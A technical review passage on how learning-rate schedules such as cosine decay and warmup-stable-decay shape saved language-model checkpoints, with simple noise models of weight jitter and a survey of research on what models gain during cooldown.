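# Interpreting model checkpoints saved before the learning rate is lowered

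## Learning-rate schedules and the checkpoints they leave

Training a neural network consists of adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its errors on example data become small. The loss is the number that measures those errors. For a language model it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. At every training step a program draws a batch, which is a small random sample of the data, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. (The rule for the shift is the optimizer. AdamW, the usual one for language models, also rescales the step weight by weight, but the learning rate still multiplies the result.)

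Each batch is a sample of the dataset, so its gradient differs randomly from the gradient over the whole dataset. This difference is called gradient noise. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly, which helps early in training, but it also adds more noise to them at every step, so late in training they jitter around a good region without settling into it. Lowering the rate towards zero reduces the jitter. Most recipes for a finished language model include this last phase, called the cooldown, annealing or decay, because the loss drops quickly during it.

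A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one training step. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a crash. Researchers also use them to study how a model develops. They compare successive checkpoints to find out when an ability appears, or test a half-trained model to guess what the finished one will be like. But the saved weights include jitter, and the amount of jitter depends on the learning rate at the time. So anyone reading a checkpoint needs to know the schedule, the rule that gives the learning rate at each step of the run.

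### Cosine decay

Cosine decay has been the standard schedule for large language models since the first GPT, according to Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. The learning rate climbs in a straight line during a short warmup of $W$ steps to a peak $\eta_{\max}$, then follows half a cosine wave down to a floor $\eta_{\min}$, which it reaches at the planned last step $S$:

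$$\eta(s)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{s}{W} & s\le W\\[2mm] \eta_{\min}+\dfrac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{s-W}{S-W}\right)\right) & W<s\le S\end{cases}$$

In a cosine schedule, the learning rate's floor is typically 10 per cent of its peak. With that floor, and ignoring warmup, the learning rate is at 98 per cent of its peak a tenth of the way through the run, 55 per cent at the halfway point and 23 per cent at three quarters. A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run is therefore partly annealed.

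A checkpoint from the middle of a cosine schedule also depends on the run's planned length. Suppose two runs use identical data, but one is planned for 100,000 steps and the other for 200,000. At step 50,000 the shorter run's learning rate is 55 per cent of the peak and the longer run's is 87 per cent, so the two checkpoints differ even though both models have seen the same text. Hägele and colleagues repeat a finding from the Chinchilla project, an earlier study of scaling language models, that a cosine run gives the best loss for a given amount of data only if its planned length matches that amount. Checkpoints from the middle of a longer run therefore understate how good the model could be. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) reproduced this with a 36-million-parameter model in *MiniCPM*, a report on a family of small language models. At each of the four lengths they tried, the lowest loss came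 from the cosine that ended there.

### Warmup-stable-decay

Hu and colleagues suspected that cosine decay works for two separable reasons: it keeps the rate high for a long time, which may help the weights find a good region, and it then lowers the rate thoroughly. Their warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) gives each job its own phase. With $T$ as the step at which the cooldown starts,

$$\eta(s)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{s}{W} & s\le W\\[2mm] \eta_{\max} & W<s\le T\\[1mm] \eta_{\max}\,f(s) & T<s\le S\end{cases}$$

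where $f$ falls from 1 towards 0. The simplest choice is a straight line, $f(s)=(S-s)/(S-T)$. Hägele and colleagues, who call the schedule "constant LR + cooldown", got somewhat better results from $f(s)=1-\sqrt{(s-T)/(S-T)}$, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. There is no fixed rule for the length of the cooldown. Hu and colleagues found 10 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) sufficient and 2.5 per cent too few. Hägele and colleagues settled on 20 per cent for most experiments, though in a run of 200,000 steps a cooldown of 10,000 nearly matched cosine.

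A checkpoint from the middle of a WSD run is unannealed because it was saved during the stable phase, at the full learning rate, as were the checkpoints at 20 and 75 per cent. Since $S$ appears only in the last line of the formula, the same checkpoint could be the midpoint of a short run or an early point in a long one. Hägele and colleagues used this to get finished models of ten different lengths from a single 200,000-step run, by starting a cooldown every 20,000 steps.

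The "full learning rate" of a WSD run is usually lower than the peak of a good cosine run. In the experiments of Hägele and colleagues, the best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, and the small model *IMU-1* (2026) was trained at 55 per cent. A well-tuned cosine run and a well-tuned WSD run therefore have nearly the same learning rate halfway through training. After that, the cosine rate keeps falling, while the WSD rate stays constant for another third of the training or more.

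### A constant rate with no planned end

Drop the last line of the WSD formula and what remains is a warmup followed by a constant:

$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\max}\,\min\left(1,\frac{s}{W}\right)$$

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes this schedule under the label WSO and, as its title announces, makes a case for leaving the cooldown out on purpose when fine-tuning is to follow. In such a run "50 per cent" has no meaning, since there is no $S$ to take half of. Every checkpoint after the warmup has the same standing, the latest one included, and whoever stops the run holds unannealed weights unless they add a cooldown. (Optimizers that average the weights as they train, such as the one that Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, extends to large language models, need no decreasing rate either, and their output is the average.)

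Developers have two practical reasons to prefer a constant learning rate. First, they need not decide in advance how long to train. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2025), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, point out that a cosine schedule requires the endpoint by the time the warmup finishes, whereas WSD requires it only when the cooldown begins, which can be at any time the developer chooses. Second, they can continue training later. At the end of a cosine run, the learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes spikes in the loss from which training recovers slowly. A stable-phase checkpoint avoids this because its rate never fell. Hu and colleagues trained a pre-decay checkpoint further at the same high rate, cooled it down, and reached the loss of a cosine run planned for the longer length from the start. The IMU-1 team chose WSD so that they could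 add newly selected data to a stable-phase checkpoint without retraining from scratch.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to continual training, where new datasets keep arriving. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) designed "infinite" schedules for this setting in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. Singh, Janson and colleagues (2025) tested one of these in *Beyond Cosine Decay*. It lowers the learning rate early from its peak to a moderate constant, holds it there until the data run out, and anneals only when someone wants a model to deploy. They call the early drop the "cooldown" and the late one "annealing", so readers used to WSD terminology can easily misread their figures. Each dataset then yields two checkpoints. Training on the next dataset continues from the one saved before annealing, and users get the annealed one.

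They compared the infinite schedule with repeated cosine cycles, and the infinite schedule did better, mostly by small margins. They trained a language model of 570 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and then on 100 billion tokens of code. Its average score on standard benchmarks was 38.6 per cent with repeated cosine and 39.3 or 40.1 per cent with the infinite schedule, depending on the constant rate. After a further stage on German text, the German benchmarks showed no difference. The infinite schedule preserved more of the old data and, at the lower constant rate, learned the new data slightly less well. So resuming "without loss" means that the restart itself does no damage, though the model can still forget old data when the new data are different.

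### Which public checkpoints are which

Most research on training dynamics uses a handful of open collections, and nearly all of those with dense checkpoints used some form of cosine.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is the most studied suite of checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each: step 0, ten early steps from 1 to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) gives the schedule for all 16 as cosine with warmup. The rate ends at a tenth of its peak, so even the last checkpoint has not had a cooldown to zero. In a preliminary release, which is still available for replication, the rate decayed to zero for the two largest models and to 10 per cent of its peak for the smaller ones. EleutherAI retrained the suite to remove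 this and other inconsistencies.

The Allen Institute for AI pretrains its OLMo models on a cosine learning-rate schedule and adds a separate stage at the end. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the team planned a cosine over 5 trillion tokens, cut off its last part, and then lowered the rate linearly to zero in a "mid-training" stage on a different data mixture. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same cosine-then-linear pattern for OLMo 1.7 and for Meta's Llama 3 at 405 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the release of all intermediate checkpoints and a different cosine for each model size. The 7-billion-parameter model began on a 5-trillion-token cosine, but the team stretched the second half so that the schedule ended at 5.93 trillion. The 32-billion-parameter model had a 5.93-trillion-token cosine that the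 team stopped at 5.5 trillion.

According to *Experiment 950* from Marin, a fully open model project at Stanford, Marin's 8-billion-parameter model was trained with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule and a variant, WSD-S, throughout. The learning rate was constant for most of the run, so the checkpoints from those stretches are unannealed in the strict sense.

The halfway figures in the table are arithmetic from the published settings, with the warmup left out.

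| Collection | Schedule in pretraining | Learning rate halfway, as a share of the peak | How the rate ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Cosine | About 55% | 10% of the peak |
| OLMo 2 | Cosine, last part cut off | More than half | Linear fall to zero in mid-training, on new data |
| Olmo 3 7B | Cosine, second half stretched | About 45% | 10% of the peak, then mid-training |
| Olmo 3 32B | Cosine, cut off at 5.5 trillion tokens | About 60% | About 10% of the peak, then mid-training |
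| Marin 8B | WSD and WSD-S | Stable-phase rate, outside cooldowns | Cooldown |

The early checkpoints in the cosine collections are also effectively unannealed, because a long cosine schedule barely lowers the learning rate at its start. For this reason, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) treated the first 90,000 steps of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model as a constant-rate run.

Checkpoint spacing also limits how a collection can be used. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints requires them to be close together, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which surveys the public suites, notes that SmolLM3 has a checkpoint only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, while Pythia has one every 2 billion. Comparing collections is also risky because a schedule's effects can persist after the cooldown. Marin's team trained three models of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. They reached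 very similar final losses, but the WSD model had the largest weights and the worst scores after fine-tuning.

### Faithful to what?

At least three things could count as the state of a training run at step 50,000: the raw weights from which the optimizer will take its next step, the slow path around which those weights fluctuate, and the annealed model that the developer would release if training stopped there. The right choice depends on the question being asked, and the snapshot with the lowest loss may be the wrong one to study.

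What a model will learn from the next few thousand batches depends on its raw weights, including their jitter, as well as the optimizer's internal state and the current learning rate. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies this kind of question by resuming training of Pythia and OLMo 2 from the released optimizer checkpoints, using the text that each model would have read next. An annealed copy would be a poor substitute for the raw checkpoint because the main run never passes through it. When the study compares checkpoints from different stages of training, it uses one learning rate for all of them, rather than each checkpoint's own, so that their positions on the cosine schedule do not drive the result.

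Other questions are about how a model changes during training. Biderman and colleagues report that after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training data. A researcher who wants to date such a change is looking for a trend over many thousands of steps, which the random displacement of the weights at any one step can obscure. Averaging over several nearby checkpoints is a natural way to reduce this noise, but a long averaging window also blurs the date of any sudden change.

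A team may also want to know, in the middle of a run, how the finished model will behave, for example whether it will pass a safety test or whether a change to the data has helped. Neither the raw weights at that point nor the path they follow is what users will get. *Train Once, Answer All* faced a similar problem in comparing a modified copy of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model with the original. It had trained the copy for only 100,000 steps and lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. So it took the original's checkpoint at step 90,000, lowered the learning rate to zero in the same way without the modifications, and compared the two annealed models. This kind of side run, which leaves the main run untouched, is a cooldown branch.

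One checkpoint can lead to many annealed models, depending on how long the cooldown lasts and which data it uses, so researchers need to specify which one they mean. OLMo 2, for example, changed its data mixture for the final stage, when the learning rate fell to zero. Annealing a mid-run OLMo 2 checkpoint on the pretraining data would show what the model had learned up to that point, but the result would still differ from the model the team would have released.

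## How a high learning rate displaces the weights

A model with a single weight is enough to show how far jitter carries a checkpoint and what it costs in loss. Near a minimum, almost any smooth loss looks like a parabola. Put the minimum at $x=0$ and write the loss above it as

$$L(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,x^2$$

The curvature $h$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The exact gradient at $x$ is $hx$, but a batch yields $hx+\xi$, where $\xi$ is gradient noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, drawn afresh at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts $\eta$ times that number:

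$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t$$

This recursion is standard in optimization theory, and Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, their work on image generators. The first term moves the weight towards the minimum by a fraction $\eta h$ of its distance. The second term adds random noise, so even a weight exactly at the minimum would leave it on the next step.

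Each kick is independent of the weight's current position, so the variances add. If $V_t$ is the variance of $x$ at step $t$, then $V_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)^2V_t+\eta^2\sigma^2$. As long as $0<\eta h<2$, the variance settles at the value where pull and kick balance. Setting $V_{t+1}=V_t=V$ gives

$$V=\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{1-(1-\eta h)^2}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}$$

The typical displacement is $\sqrt V$, and the average excess loss is

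$$\tfrac{1}{2}hV=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the same floor slightly differently, starting from the variance of the whole kick, $\eta^2\sigma^2$. When $\eta h$ is small, the excess loss is close to $\eta\sigma^2/4$, which does not depend on the curvature, though the displacement still does.

### Stiff and flat directions

The table compares a stiff direction, $h=10$, with a flat one, $h=0.01$, both with $\sigma^2=1$. Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta h$ of the old displacement, so about 37 per cent remains after $1/(\eta h)$ steps, the number given in the last column.

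| Learning rate | Direction | Excess loss | Typical displacement | Memory in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stiff, $h=10$ | 0.0026 | 0.023 | 10 |
| 0.01 | Flat, $h=0.01$ | 0.0025 | 0.71 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | Stiff, $h=10$ | 0.00025 | 0.0071 | 100 |
| 0.001 | Flat, $h=0.01$ | 0.00025 | 0.22 | 100,000 |

The weights drift about 30 times as far from the minimum along the flat direction as along the stiff one, yet the two displacements raise the loss by almost the same amount. Gradients pull the weights back only weakly along the flat direction, so noise in the updates accumulates there. You can therefore tell very little from a checkpoint's loss about how far its weights are from the minimum.

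A tenfold lower learning rate cuts the excess loss about tenfold, but the displacement only by a factor of about 3, the square root of 10. These reductions hold only after the weights have settled at the new rate, and the last column shows how long this takes. Suppose the rate drops at once from 0.01 to 0.001 and training continues for 10,000 steps. The stiff direction settles within a few hundred steps. In the flat direction, the typical displacement falls only from 0.71 to 0.65, and the excess loss from 0.0025 to 0.0021. In this model, a short cooldown removes most of the displacement along stiff directions but leaves most of it along flat ones.

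*Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses a model with one fast and one slow direction to turn this into a rule for schedules. The cooldown should last at least as long as the fast direction takes to relax, but much less time than the slow direction takes.

Some directions are so flat that the weights never settle along them, even in the stable phase. With $h=0.0001$ and $\eta=0.01$, the memory is a million steps. After 100,000 steps, the weights are still following something close to a random walk along such a direction and are about 3 units from where they started. This displacement adds only 0.0005 to the loss.

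### Many directions at once

A real network has as many directions as weights. Its curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, and along each eigenvector of that matrix the one-dimensional recursion holds with its own curvature $h_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. The excess losses then add up:

$$\text{excess loss}=\sum_i\frac{\eta\,\sigma_i^2}{2\,(2-\eta h_i)}\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) treats the matrix version and gives the condition for it to settle, a learning rate below $2/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. Above that limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before.

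With ten stiff directions and ninety flat ones like those in the table, the total excess loss at a learning rate of 0.01 is 0.25. The stiff directions contribute a tenth of that loss but only about 0.01% of the squared distance from the minimum. Almost all of the displacement between two such checkpoints would therefore be in the flat directions, where moving a given distance changes the loss very little.

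This result assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is doubtful. When a model's predicted probabilities match the data, the covariance of the gradients from single examples equals the Hessian, so stiffer directions are also noisier. If $\sigma^2$ stays at 1 for the stiff direction but falls to 0.001 for the flat one, in proportion to its curvature, the weights wander about 0.023 along both, and the flat direction adds a thousandth as much loss as the stiff one. The factor of 30 is best read as one end of a range.

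So far the minimum has stood still, but a model in mid-training is still learning. The simplest way to add this is to give the valley floor a slope $g$ along a second weight $y$:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}h\,x^2-g\,y$$

The weight $y$ advances by $\eta g$ per step, which lowers the floor under it by $\eta g^2$. Suppose $h=10$, $g=0.01$, the noise acts only across the valley, and two runs start on the floor. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, the floor under the first run has dropped by 0.001, but the jitter adds 0.0026, so the loss is 0.0016 above its starting value. The second run, at a rate of 0.001, is only 0.00015 above its starting value, although it has moved only a tenth as far along the valley. If the first run's rate is then lowered to 0.001 for 200 more steps, its loss falls to about 0.0007 below the start, while the second run's loss hardly changes.

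### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the loss of real language models has roughly this shape, which they call a river valley. The river is a curve along the bottom on which the gradient always points in the direction of least curvature. All other directions are hillsides with clearly higher curvature. At a high learning rate the weights move quickly downstream while swinging between the hillsides, and the swinging hides their progress until the cooldown.

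Their theorem splits the expected loss into the loss of the river at the point reached, which depends on the sum of all learning rates so far, and a hill component equal to $(d-1)\eta\sigma^2/2$ for $d$ weights. (At small $\eta h$, applying the quadratic formula to their update rule gives half that constant but the same proportionality to $\eta$.) The proof assumes that the river is straight, with no noise along it and equal noise in every direction across it. As the learning rate decays, the hill component shrinks with it, and the weights continue downstream more slowly.

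If the cooldown also makes progress along the river, going back to the stable-phase checkpoint throws that progress away. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed WSD-S, the variant that Marin used, which raises the learning rate again and continues from the annealed weights. For models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens, WSD-S reached a lower validation loss than ordinary WSD with the same total compute.

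Why should language produce such a valley? Their answer rests on the difference between predictable and unpredictable tokens, which they work out in a toy language of cities and residents' names. The model keeps a separate set of scores for each city and turns them into probabilities for the names. At the minimum, the total curvature of one city's loss equals

$$U=1-\sum_j P_j^2$$

where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. A city where 90 per cent of people share one name and 10 per cent another has $U=0.18$. A city with three names at 30, 40 and 30 per cent has $U=0.66$. Uncertain predictions therefore make steep walls, because the model has to balance several probabilities and a small error in any direction costs loss. Nearly certain facts make flat directions: the model can keep raising one score, with less and less left to gain.

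Wen and colleagues tried this on 3,600 synthetic cities, half with nearly deterministic residents' names and half with highly varied ones, and reproduced the WSD loss curve. They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences naming residents of the cities, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay. The decay tended to help more for cities with more varied names, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.388). For the near-deterministic cities, the constant-rate model had the lower loss. This suggests that a stable-phase checkpoint may already predict near-certain facts well while doing badly where several answers are about equally likely.

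The theorem assumes equal noise, but at the toy language's minimum, the noise covariance of a single example equals the Hessian exactly. The uncertain cities, where the loss curves more steeply, therefore also have more noise. As a result, the theorem and the toy model predict different amounts of wandering in directions where the loss curves less.

### A rival explanation from convex theory

The same loss curve follows from much weaker assumptions. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) computes a known bound for SGD on convex losses (those with a single bowl and no separate valleys) at each step of cosine and WSD schedules. The resulting curves closely resemble the validation losses of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop when the cooldown begins.

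The bound concerns the last set of weights, as opposed to the best or the average set, and this matters. For a constant learning rate over $T$ steps, with the best choice of rate, it is

$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}\,\sqrt{1+1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{T-1}}$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the start to the minimum and $G$ bounds the size of the gradients. The sum under the root grows like the logarithm of $T$ because a step with $n$ more steps to follow adds a term of about $1/n$. The last steps contribute most because few steps remain to damp their noise. A cooldown makes those steps small, which removes the logarithm. For 100,000 steps and a cooldown of 20 per cent, the factor in front of $DG/\sqrt T$ falls from about 3.6 to about 2.7.

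The drop appears only if the gradients stay large. When Schaipp and colleagues assumed that the gradients shrink during training, the curve lost its sharp bend. Gradient noise keeps gradients large, and kinks in the loss can too. Schaipp and colleagues found the same drop when they ran gradient descent without random batches on a two-dimensional convex function with kinks.

Their theory also predicts that the best peak learning rate for a cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for WSD, close to what Hägele and colleagues measured. It implies that a run extended to twice its length should continue at about half its learning rate. When they tried this on models of 124 and 210 million parameters, the validation loss improved by around 0.01. They acknowledge that the theorem covers SGD on convex losses, while they trained the models with AdamW on non-convex losses, and that they can't explain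 why the match is so good.

The two accounts conflict less than the framing suggests. The sloping valley in the worked example above is a convex function, and Wen and colleagues use the same function as their simplest river valley. Schaipp and colleagues show that explaining the loss curve doesn't require a special landscape. The river valley account also includes claims about which directions the weights jitter in and which they make progress in, and only measurements on the weights can support those claims.

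### Measurements along WSD runs

Wen and colleagues drew straight lines between checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and computed the loss at points along them. Between two stable-phase checkpoints, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss dipped in the middle, like a cross-section of a valley. They also started a cooldown at 20 billion tokens and ended it at 25 billion. Along the line between the checkpoints at its start and end, the loss fell smoothly.

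Belloni and colleagues asked in January 2026 whether any of this is special to language models. They trained two very different networks with AdamW on WSD schedules that ended at zero:

- a language model of 160 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens that it saw only once, with a cooldown of 20 per cent;
- an image classifier of 334,000 parameters (a small convolutional network, or CNN), on 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures, with a cooldown of 35 per cent.

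Both networks showed the pattern that Wen and colleagues had found. The loss was convex along the line from the 80 per cent point of the stable phase to the end of that phase, and it fell steadily along the line from the start of the cooldown to its end. So the pattern does not depend on language or on the transformer architecture. This weakens the argument that predictable tokens are the sole cause, although some pictures are also harder to classify than others.

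The quadratic model predicts both patterns without a river valley. If two checkpoints have independent displacements, their midpoint has half the variance and hence half the excess loss. If one checkpoint is jittery and the other annealed, the excess loss falls steadily along the line from the first to the second. Interpolation plots therefore confirm that the weights fluctuate around a point with lower loss, but any bowl-shaped loss would produce the same plots. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies how the shape of a cooldown trades bias against variance, also plots the landscape during cooldown and interprets the result as support for the river valley.

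Belloni and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the weights varied most during the last fifth of the stable phase, and did the same for the first fifth of the cooldown. They multiplied each direction by the Hessian at the start of the cooldown to measure the curvature along it. In both networks, the curvature was higher along the early-cooldown direction. This fits the river valley picture, in which smaller steps let the weights descend walls that they had been bouncing between.

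The effect is modest, however. For the language model, the plotted values are around 0.0004 to 0.0005 for both directions, while the largest curvature at that point is roughly 6. Both movements are almost entirely along flat directions, and the cooldown's is only somewhat less flat. Their finding that a single direction accounted for at least about 40 per cent of the variance of the weights in each phase needs similar care. They take this as a sign that each phase has its own main direction, but a long random walk in many dimensions, with no preferred direction, already has about 61 per cent of its variance in one component.

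They also tested the assumptions behind the convex account. At nearly every point they sampled after the warmup, the downhill direction had a component towards the final weights, a condition called weak quasi-convexity. This helps to explain why convex theory works so well here. They also compared AdamW's steps with those of SGD and found that the cosine of the angle between them was always positive. For the language model it was only about 0.1 to 0.2, an angle of roughly 80 degrees. That is far better agreement than chance would give in 160 million dimensions, but the steps still point in very different directions.

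The picture of a single bowl applies only to some learning rates. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers at many constant rates, then lowered each rate to several smaller values. When the starting rate was in a narrow band just above the rates at which training converges, the resulting models were close together, and the error stayed low on the line between them. They describe this as bouncing between the walls of a bowl. When the starting rate was higher, the models ended up far apart, with worse accuracy and a barrier between them. A checkpoint's excess loss is measured against the nearby minimum, and above that band it is unclear which minimum that is.

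### The curvature changes too

The quadratic model keeps the curvature $h$ fixed while $\eta$ falls, but in real networks the curvature rises. Belloni and colleagues found that sharpness, the largest curvature, increased during the cooldown in both of their networks, from around 6 to around 7 in the language model and severalfold in the CNN.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) estimates the 25 largest curvatures of the loss for a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with cooldowns starting at several points. During the stable phase, the largest rose briefly and the others stayed low. Whenever the learning rate decayed, all 25 rose, and so did the sum of all the curvatures. Training at a higher peak learning rate led to flatter regions.

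The stability limit offers one explanation. Training is unstable along any direction with $h>2/\eta$, so a high rate keeps the weights away from very sharp regions. In full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then stay near that value, which is called the edge of stability. Lowering the rate raises this limit. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested this explanation on public checkpoints. The models were too large to measure sharpness directly, so they measured how much a model's predictions change when small random numbers are added to its weights. In two WSD models, Apertus with 8 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, this quantity stayed flat through the stable phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. They caution that the evidence is correlational, and that nobody has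 proved that language models follow the edge-of-stability pattern, since they are trained with random batches and adaptive optimizers.

A sharper region raises the excess loss substantially only in directions near the limit. Far below the limit, the excess loss is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ whatever the curvature. Near it, the factor $2-\eta h$ is small, so the excess loss is much larger. With $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $h=190$, the excess loss is 0.05, twenty times that of the directions in the table. If the learning rate then falls to 0.001, the excess loss drops about 180-fold if the curvature stays the same, but only tenfold if the curvature rises to 1,900 in step with the new limit.

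Annealing a stable-phase checkpoint therefore removes noise from the weights and also moves them into a region that the high learning rate had kept them out of. That move alone will change quantities that depend on curvature.

Real valleys can also be lopsided, and then even the average position of the jittering weights is away from the minimum, on the gentler side. Hu, Chen and colleagues prove this for a constant learning rate and a simple function that is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. The shift is slight at small rates. With $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma^2=1$ and moderate lopsidedness (their parameter $a$ set to 0.5), it is about 0.001, compared with a typical jitter of 0.07. But the shift grows in proportion to $\eta$, and the jitter only in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta}$.

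### Batch size and Adam

Averaging the gradient over a batch of $b$ examples reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_1^2/b$, where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance for a single example. Far below the stability limit, the excess loss under SGD is then $\eta\sigma_1^2/(4b)$, so a tenfold larger batch lowers it as much as a tenfold lower learning rate does. The larger batch needs a tenth as many steps to settle, but each step uses ten times as much data, so both methods use the same number of tokens. Near the stability limit, a larger batch reduces the excess loss in the stiffest directions less than a lower learning rate does, because it leaves $\eta h$ unchanged.

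Adam, on which AdamW is based, changes the dependence on the noise. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Late in training that size is mostly noise, so the divisor is about $\sigma$ and the effective learning rate about $\eta/\sigma$. Put this into the formulas for small $\eta h$, and the excess loss becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{4}=\frac{\eta\sigma}{4}$$

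With Adam, the excess loss grows with $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. This argument is only rough, but *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) reaches a matching result for SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Near a minimum, SignSGD's final loss is almost linear in the noise level, while SGD's is quadratic. Halving the excess loss therefore takes four times the batch size with Adam, but only twice with SGD. Displacements along a direction also last longer as the noise grows, for about $\sigma/(\eta h)$ steps.

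Adam also changes how the jitter divides between stiff and flat directions. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) covers the general case, in which the optimizer rescales the gradient and the noise can have any covariance. The table compares the flat direction, $h=0.01$, with the stiff one, $h=10$, assuming for simplicity that each weight is its own direction of curvature. The entries are calculated from the model, not measured.

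| Gradient noise | Optimizer | Displacement, flat against stiff | Excess loss, flat against stiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | SGD or Adam | About 30 times | Equal |
| Variance proportional to curvature | SGD | Equal | 1/1,000 |
| Variance proportional to curvature | Adam | About 6 times | About 1/30 |

The last row is probably the closest of the three to a language model trained with AdamW, because the noise should be stronger in the stiff directions. If so, most of the distance between an unannealed checkpoint and its minimum would still be along the flat directions. Most of the excess loss would come from the stiff directions, unless the flat ones outnumber them by a wide margin.

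## What a model gains during cooldown

The loss falls when the learning rate does, and there are two possible explanations. The model may have already learned everything in the stable phase, with the cooldown only removing random noise in the weights that hid it. In that case, a good enough average of unannealed weights could recover what the annealed model has learned. Alternatively, the model may keep learning during the cooldown, both from the new batches and because small steps let the weights reach places that large steps overshoot. No processing of the unannealed weights could then supply what is missing.

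If cooldown only removes noise from the weights, the average of many noisy copies should do as well as an annealed model. The choice of cooldown batches should hardly matter if they come from the same data mixture as before, and lowering the learning rate should never raise the loss. If the model also learns during cooldown, longer or faster cooldowns should reach a lower loss even after the noise has been averaged out, and the finished model should show traces of the data it saw last.

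The river valley theory of Wen and colleagues predicts some of both, because the weights keep moving along the valley floor in proportion to the learning rate. A linear cooldown over the last 20 per cent of a run averages half the full rate, so it adds 10 units of progress to the 80 from the earlier steps, or 11 per cent of the total. With the square-root shape that Hägele and colleagues preferred, the share is about 8 per cent.

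### Bias and variance of a cooldown

Dremov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained a language model of 210 million parameters at a constant learning rate for 26,400 steps (2.7 billion tokens), saved it, and started every cooldown from that checkpoint. A standard cooldown lowered the rate to zero over 6,600 more steps. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, equals the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss. It dropped sharply once the cooldown began and closely followed the learning rate curve, but its final value depended on the cooldown's shape.

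To find out why, they ran each shape nine times on the same data in nine different random orders, and averaged the weights of the nine resulting models. As a reference they used a better solution, $m^*$, which was the average of nine models with a cooldown five times as long on the same data, repeated. Writing $m_i$ for the nine models of one shape and $\bar m$ for their average, they split the gap to the reference into two parts:

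$$\frac19\sum_i L(m_i)-L(m^*)=\underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac19\sum_i L(m_i)-L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is the loss that averaging removes. It arises because the batches come in a different order in each run, so each run ends somewhere slightly different. The bias is the gap that remains after averaging.

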